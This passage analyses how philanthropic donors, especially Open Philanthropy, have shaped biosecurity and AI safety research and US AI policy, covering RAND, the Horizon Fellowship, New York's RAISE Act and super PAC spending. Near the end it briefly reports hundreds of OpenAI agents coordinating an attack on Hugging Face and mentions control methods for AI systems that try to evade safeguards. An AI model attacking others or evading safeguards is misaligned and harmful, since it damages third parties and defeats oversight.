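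Another reply is that the extreme cases were already short of money. The survey *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* found that private donors had given little to prevent global biological catastrophes or to develop protective technology, though one reader disputed the finding on technology. Open Philanthropy could therefore have been filling a gap, as foundations should according to the discovery argument. This would not answer Lentzos's complaint about people, because a foundation can fund a subject quickly but training an expert on biological weapons takes years, and in the meantime a new programme has to hire experts away from other work.

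COVID-19 arrived the following year, killed millions of people and made preparing for pandemics look wise. But it was not an attack, and many of the precautions that would have helped against it would also help with smaller outbreaks. In more recent tests, AI systems outperform human experts on some virology tasks, which weakens Lentzos's argument that expertise is a barrier but does not affect her point about motive.

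### A near-monoculture

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had worked on AI policy at the White House, made a similar complaint about AI safety research in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They called the field a "near-monoculture" and its technical agenda inadequate. They wanted a sociotechnical approach, in which researchers study an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it. Besides asking whether a model follows instructions, as an engineer might, these researchers would ask who gives the instructions and who can refuse the results.

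Part of the dispute is how to define the field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that counts any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety research. Work to stop a hiring program from discriminating against women would qualify. They argue that researchers and organisations in the field often think and talk about it in ways that conflict with this definition. A donor who defines "AI safety" more narrowly can exclude such work without having to reject a proposal for it.

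*From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (Ahmed, 2023) describes how a shared outlook could spread. Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton traced the field's funding and found a closely connected set of online forums, career advisers, forecasters, research groups and prize competitions, some offering up to $1 million. A student might read *Superintelligence*, join a forum, get career advice from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, and then find a job in AI alignment. Newcomers who do not share the movement's philosophy still have to pass through institutions built by people who do, so perspective filtering begins before anyone applies for a research grant.

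Ahmed asks whether other views will be crowded out, but does not measure whether they have been. Some people in the field say it is more varied than its critics think. In *Intellectual diversity in AI safety*, one researcher describes starting work on the subject without having read *Superintelligence*, and knowing about MIRI but disliking its approach. This is only one person's account, but Campos and Schiff also find deep disagreements. Yudkowsky and his colleagues think alignment is extremely hard and that AI may improve very suddenly. Researchers such as Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei expected slower change and thought that experiments on real systems would help. People in the field still disagree about whether safety-minded AI companies reduce the danger or have done more than anyone to increase it.

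Both descriptions can be right. Researchers may argue fiercely about how to prevent an AI catastrophe while rarely asking whether that risk deserves more attention than discrimination or surveillance. Parmar similarly criticized the big foundations.

In one attempt to widen the discussion, Lazar helped to organise a meeting in November 2023 between AI safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by working outside universities, researchers escaped academia's baggage but may have lost some of its strengths. One such strength is formal peer review, and Campos and Schiff note that the field's forums publish a lot of research without it.

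### Donors who steered and donors who agreed

The dates suggest that researchers took up AI risk before the large donors did. MIRI turned to the dangers of AI in 2005, and FHI was hiring AI safety researchers by 2011. Musk gave $10 million in 2015, and Open Philanthropy began its programme in 2016. The European Union's grant for research on human enhancement is the clearest case of a funder changing what FHI studied. FHI largely dropped that subject once it had other money.

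In some cases the researchers seem to have persuaded the donors. Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy's work on AI, discussed existential risk with two of MIRI's leaders in January 2014. In the transcript (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), he says he is interested in global catastrophic risks rather than existential ones. By 2021, Cremer and Kemp thought his essays strongly echoed the techno-utopian approach. He may have changed his mind because of the arguments, the progress of AI or the people around him, but not because of any payment from MIRI.

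Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time of that conversation, later became a grant-maker at Open Philanthropy. Writing as lukeprog, he says he has held his pessimistic view of superintelligence since 2010. When a donor hires from the groups it might fund, they already agree on most things, so there is little disagreement for grants to change. His sincerity is not in doubt, but an applicant who thinks the danger is exaggerated will probably find it harder to convince him than one who has shared his worry for years.

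A donor can change a field by funding people who already agree with it. According to Campos and Schiff, influence moved after 2015 from MIRI's circle to a group around Karnofsky, Christiano and Amodei, who preferred experiments and close work with AI companies. Open Philanthropy's money helped that group train students, hold conferences and start new organisations. Nobody had to tell MIRI's theorists to change their views for their share of the field to shrink. The donor was probably not the only cause, since better AI models would have made experiments more attractive anyway.

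The case that donors steer research is stronger in biosecurity, because the money there went to researchers who were already working on other subjects. If Lentzos is right, some of them changed what they worked on when a new funder arrived. They may have found the foundation's reasoning convincing, or they may have followed it because the foundation was paying salaries.

Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, acknowledged in 2025 that it had been slow to see how useful technical safety research had become, and said it was glad that a smaller fund had paid for some of it in the meantime. It also wrote that Good Ventures sometimes turns down opportunities that Open Philanthropy's staff consider outstanding. For example, some conservative groups might do influential work on AI policy but may not be a good fit for Good Ventures, so they would need another donor.

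## Disputes over donors and influence in existential risk policy

Open Philanthropy has paid both researchers and people who advise governments, and since 2023 politicians and journalists have accused it of steering American policy on AI. Their evidence is uneven. Often it shows only an association, such as a shared donor or a former employer. This does not establish that the donor had access, meaning that people it supported were in a position to persuade officials, or influence, meaning that officials did something they would not have done without its money.

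### RAND and the executive order on AI

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies developing the most powerful models to give the government information about their training and safety tests. In December Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section containing this requirement. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

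Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, repeated Politico's account in a letter to RAND (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He added that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to a Senate subcommittee. But Alstott testified less than six weeks before Biden signed the order, when it was probably well advanced, so he may have been recommending measures he knew were already in the draft. RAND's own admission that it contributed to the order is better evidence.

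Cruz said Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023. That is about 6% of what the US government paid RAND in an average year, according to the Quincy Institute's figures. Open Philanthropy's grant page, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023), dates $10.5 million of this to October, the month of the order. That gift came too late to pay for much of the drafting, though RAND may have been expecting it. The other $5.5 million or so came in April and could have paid for some of the work.

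RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend the October gift as he saw fit. He had the same discretion over $2.5 million given in April 2024, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*, and over a later $6 million. He gave the $6 million to the centre that Alstott had directed, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*. Luke Muehlhauser, the former head of MIRI, recommended the April 2024 gift, which was made because Matheny's earlier work, including in the White House, had impressed the foundation, according to the grant record.

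Matheny had held senior White House posts until June 2022, so he didn't need a donor to introduce him to officials. Open Philanthropy gave a well-connected man it trusted more money to spend on AI policy, which is an example of perspective filtering. RAND influenced the order, but the grant records and the letter contain no evidence that Open Philanthropy influenced RAND's advice. The White House could have asked RAND for help even without private funding, since the government is RAND's main client.

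Cruz's letter is partisan and gets some things wrong. It calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", but its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It also lists Matheny as a member of the trust that oversees Anthropic. He was a member when Biden signed the order, but he left in December 2023, nine months before Cruz wrote, to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

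President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Sixteen months later, technology billionaires talked him out of signing his own AI order, according to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. Kahn names Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, as key figures in the lobbying. If Kahn is right, they had at least as much influence as RAND did. Their influence is also harder for reporters and senators to trace, because a private conversation with a president leaves much less evidence than a think tank's drafts or a foundation's grant pages.

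### Staff on other people's payrolls

While Matheny was at the White House, he recruited Ben Buchanan from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy had paid to set up. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses official records to describe the arrangement, under which Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university every month.

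Buchanan helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged Trump to keep. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered government. Some critics see this as a conflict of interest. But taxpayers paid Buchanan's salary, and the newspaper itself accepts that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He clearly influenced the chip policy, but Moskovitz's connection to it is only an association.

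Private money plays a more direct part in the Horizon Fellowship, which pays people to work on AI, biotechnology and other new technologies for one or two years in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. American law allows this. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports nine fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others in the White House and the defence and commerce departments. Many of them later got permanent government jobs.

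The Horizon Institute, which runs the fellowship, started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from eleven funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures supplied 39% of that money. Another 46% came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on gifts from donors they need not name. The institute says that its donors span the ideological spectrum, but outsiders can't check this because they can't see who gave nearly half the money.

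Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, called the fellowship a conflict of interest and said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". This overstates the case, because AI companies do not employ the fellows. The institute replied that host offices direct the fellows' work, and that it does not take policy positions or screen applicants for ideology. Some fellows have published essays arguing against the more apocalyptic warnings about AI.

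In the most suggestive example, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a fellow and then introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Banks may have asked for a fellow because he already cared about China and chips. A researcher could separate that explanation from the fellows' influence by comparing all the offices that asked for a fellow and got one with those that asked and did not. Until someone does this, the placements are only weak evidence of influence, though they are strong evidence of access.

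Congress accepts outside help partly because it has few experts of its own. Lenhart (2026), in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, reports that committees have just over half as many staff as at their peak in the early 1990s. Irwin (2026) reported for the news site Transformer that in October 2026 no member of the House appeared to have an employee who worked only on AI. Representative Nate Moran was about to hire the first.

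The Federation of American Scientists reports in *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) that 3,700 people applied for its latest fellowship in AI safety policy. An organisation that picks fellows from thousands of applicants has great power over which views reach officials, even if it never asks applicants about their politics.

Other private donors paid for government staff before existential risk donors did. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid staff at the White House science office while Schmidt held large investments in AI companies. Congress could remove the problem by paying for its own experts, at little cost by federal standards.

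### The fight over New York's AI law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents. Assembly member Alex Bores, a former software engineer, and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the act. Bores says he sent the main AI companies an early draft in about October 2024 and a second that December, and that some sent back detailed comments.

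Several trade associations asked lawmakers to reject New York's RAISE Act in a letter published by the R Street Institute as *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. After the bill passed, its opponents turned to Governor Kathy Hochul, who could demand changes before signing it. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against this and other New York bills, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta also concentrated their lobbying in the state on such bills.

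Both sides raised money for Hochul's re-election. According to the San Francisco Public Press, AI experts and software engineers gave nearly $250,000 at a dinner that Bores co-hosted in October 2025. Hochul later went to San Francisco to raise funds with help from Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill.

Hochul signed the act in December on condition that lawmakers quickly rewrite it. Bores and Gounardes introduced the agreed amendment in January 2026.

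| | Act as passed | Agreed amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those spending over $100 million on computing for training | Those with revenue over $500 million |
| Highest fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Highest fine, repeat violation | $30 million | $3 million |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) | Companies must report it | Companies must report it only if it leads to death or injury |

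The Public Press found that the sections taken from a California law, SB 53, were about a 95% match with the original. Gounardes said that he and Bores had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists, and that Hochul's office had insisted on the Californian approach. This is good evidence of industry influence, though not proof. Hochul may have wanted the two states to have similar rules regardless of industry pressure, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) mentions a report that she had preferred an even simpler penalty of $1 million. The Public Press also disclosed that a grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism had supported its article, so philanthropy paid for some of the scrutiny of the industry's campaign.

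The large sums came later, when Bores ran for Congress. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, wanted light regulation and a single national standard. Super PACs are political committees that can spend without limit but may not coordinate with candidates. The network's donors included the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores in the June 2026 Democratic primary, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

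Neither network gained much from its spending. Public First outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one, but its candidate lost. Leading the Future defeated Bores, but the winner went on to endorse "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026). Bores had warned that the spending would frighten other legislators away from regulating AI. That has not happened so far in New York, where a proposed successor to the RAISE Act would require audits by independent, state-licensed firms and might limit companies' computing power (StateScoop, *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026). Leading the Future also spent $200,000 to support Moran, who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

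Across the whole election, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress. In the closest races, most of the Republicans either camp supported lost. Money seems to have influenced one governor's decision on a bill more than it influenced voters.

### How much larger industry's budgets are

Defenders of safety donors often reply that companies spend far more on influence. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, told POGO's news division that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), which quotes him, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had spent about $37 million on federal lobbying since the start of 2024, about half of it in 2026.

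POGO's lobbying total for the three companies is large, but not much more than the $30.1 million in grants that the Horizon Institute received over three years. Donors gave hundreds of millions of dollars to AI safety and security in 2024. Most of their money pays for research and training rather than lobbying. The companies' total also leaves out advertising, state lobbying and super PACs, two of which received $65 million from Meta. Still, Public First's spending on Bores shows that Steinhauser is wrong to say all the money is on one side. Anthropic, one of the three companies in POGO's total, also favours more regulation than its rivals.

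### Donors who own part of Anthropic

Some AI safety donors were already investing in AI before most of today's AI companies existed. Campos and Schiff recount that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, MIRI's lead donor, who became DeepMind's first investor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER, led the 2021 funding round in which Moskovitz bought his stake in Anthropic. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) report in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has also invested in Anthropic, pledged $3.5 million to help Bores.

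Moskovitz's stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million by 2025, when he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. His giving would never have made sense as a way to enrich himself. Open Philanthropy had given $330 million to work on AI by 2023, so the grants would have had to raise the value of a $500 million stake by about two-thirds to break even. But a conflict of interest needn't involve greed. A donor who has backed a company because he trusts its founders may find it hard to believe that they are making the danger worse, and may choose grantees who share his trust.

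Moskovitz no longer profits personally after the transfer, but the charity now has a financial interest in Anthropic. If the shares doubled in value, the charity would have another $500 million to give away. Some of its grantees study how dangerous Anthropic's models are or advise governments on regulating them, so their future funding could depend partly on the company's success. Selling the shares would solve this problem, but the charity might have much less to spend if it sold early.

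Another reply is that safety donors support rules that would cost their own companies money. The RAISE Act is a fair example, since Anthropic would have had to obey it. Cruz and others argue that such rules help established companies because smaller ones can't afford to comply. If that were the main effect, it would be odd for OpenAI's president to pay for a campaign against the rules. The act also applied only to developers that spent more than $100 million on training, which excluded nearly all small companies.

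Other examples are weaker. Limits on selling chips to China hurt Nvidia, but they probably help Anthropic because they also hurt its Chinese competitors. Anthropic was the only large AI company to support SB 53 publicly, but it spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill, and lawmakers cut the fines and removed a requirement for outside audits before passing it. Public support for a law that has become inexpensive to obey is weak evidence that a company is willing to bear costs. A stricter test would be whether groups funded by Moskovitz criticise Anthropic as sharply as they criticise OpenAI when both companies do the same thing.

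Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money not go to elections. The condition has limited effect, because a group that gets restricted money for its other work can spend more of its unrestricted money on candidates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million.

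These connections have made it easier to dismiss warnings about AI as marketing. Crozier (2026) charges in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that Anthropic's allies back organisations that publicise AI's harms. The Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", although critics cited in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) say these attacks distract from growing public concern. An association with Anthropic is a good reason to check a group's claims, but it doesn't make them false. The foundation's grant pages make some of this checking possible, and Cruz cited them as evidence against the foundation.

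### What the main donor will not fund

Some critics say Moskovitz's concern for his reputation limits what the field can do. When Open Philanthropy acknowledged that Good Ventures turns down some good opportunities, it said certain conservative groups might be a poor "fit" and did not mention reputation.

Open Philanthropy tells other donors that it can usually find them opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the least valuable AI safety grants that Good Ventures makes. If Good Ventures cared only about cost-effectiveness and could fund anything, it would take those better opportunities first and the gap would close. The figure therefore suggests that limits on what Good Ventures funds keep it from making some better grants, although the figure may be optimistic because it comes from an appeal to donors.

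One explanation is reputation, and another is that the same money does more good when it comes from a different donor. Open Philanthropy argues that right-of-centre groups benefit from donors who are recognisably right of centre, and European groups from European donors. A conservative think tank that took Moskovitz's money might lose the trust of the legislators it wanted to persuade. In that case, Good Ventures would be right to stay away even if its founders did not care about their reputation. Under either explanation, a conservative group that needs money will be short of it until another donor appears.

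Several independent funders would make the field less dependent on one couple's preferences. More donors have arrived, but not all of them are independent. Open Philanthropy's staff advise more than twenty of them and prepare lists of suggested grants for each. Donors who take the advice add money without much widening the range of work that gets funded, although they can refuse a suggestion or ask for something the staff would not have chosen. Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund choose their grants separately, so they offer a better second chance to applicants Open Philanthropy has turned down.

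### Safety research inside the companies

Researchers at AI companies can study the newest models, and the data and methods used to train them, before anyone else. Outsiders usually have to wait for a release, and some models are never fully released. In 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The precaution was sensible, but it kept most independent researchers from checking Anthropic's claims about the model.

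Donors have partly got round this by paying for tests instead of access. Open Philanthropy supported Cybench, which measures how well AI can hack, and LAB-Bench, which covers biology. It says that evaluators, including national AI safety institutes, now use these tests on models before release. This may be the least disputed influence of private money on AI policy. Outside researchers decide what to measure, although the companies still see the results first. Redwood Research, another grantee, developed methods to keep AI systems under control even if they try to evade their safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute has taken up this work.

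Outsiders have more freedom to publish. A university researcher can test a released model and report the results without asking its maker, while a company employee usually needs the employer's approval. The complaints about OpenAI's economic research concerned this power to withhold approval. In 2026, after hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face, the nonprofit evaluator METR published an investigation. But outsiders who want to see unreleased models or internal records need a company's cooperation, and a group that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Amodei has called for independent evaluators inside AI companies. They would have more freedom if the law, rather than the company, gave them the right to work there.

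Career prospects can also discourage criticism. Open Philanthropy funds a training programme, ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, which reports that 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security, some of them at AI companies. A young researcher on a donor's stipend may therefore be testing models made by a future employer.

Company staff are sometimes freer to criticise than this suggests. In 2026 OpenAI employees objected so strongly to Brockman's support for Leading the Future that he withdrew a $25 million donation, according to Hashim and Irwin. Publishing an unwelcome finding might have been riskier for them than objecting to their president's politics. Still, OpenAI needs skilled staff who could easily work for a competitor. A foundation can replace a dissatisfied grantee much more easily, and the grantee may have nowhere else to apply.
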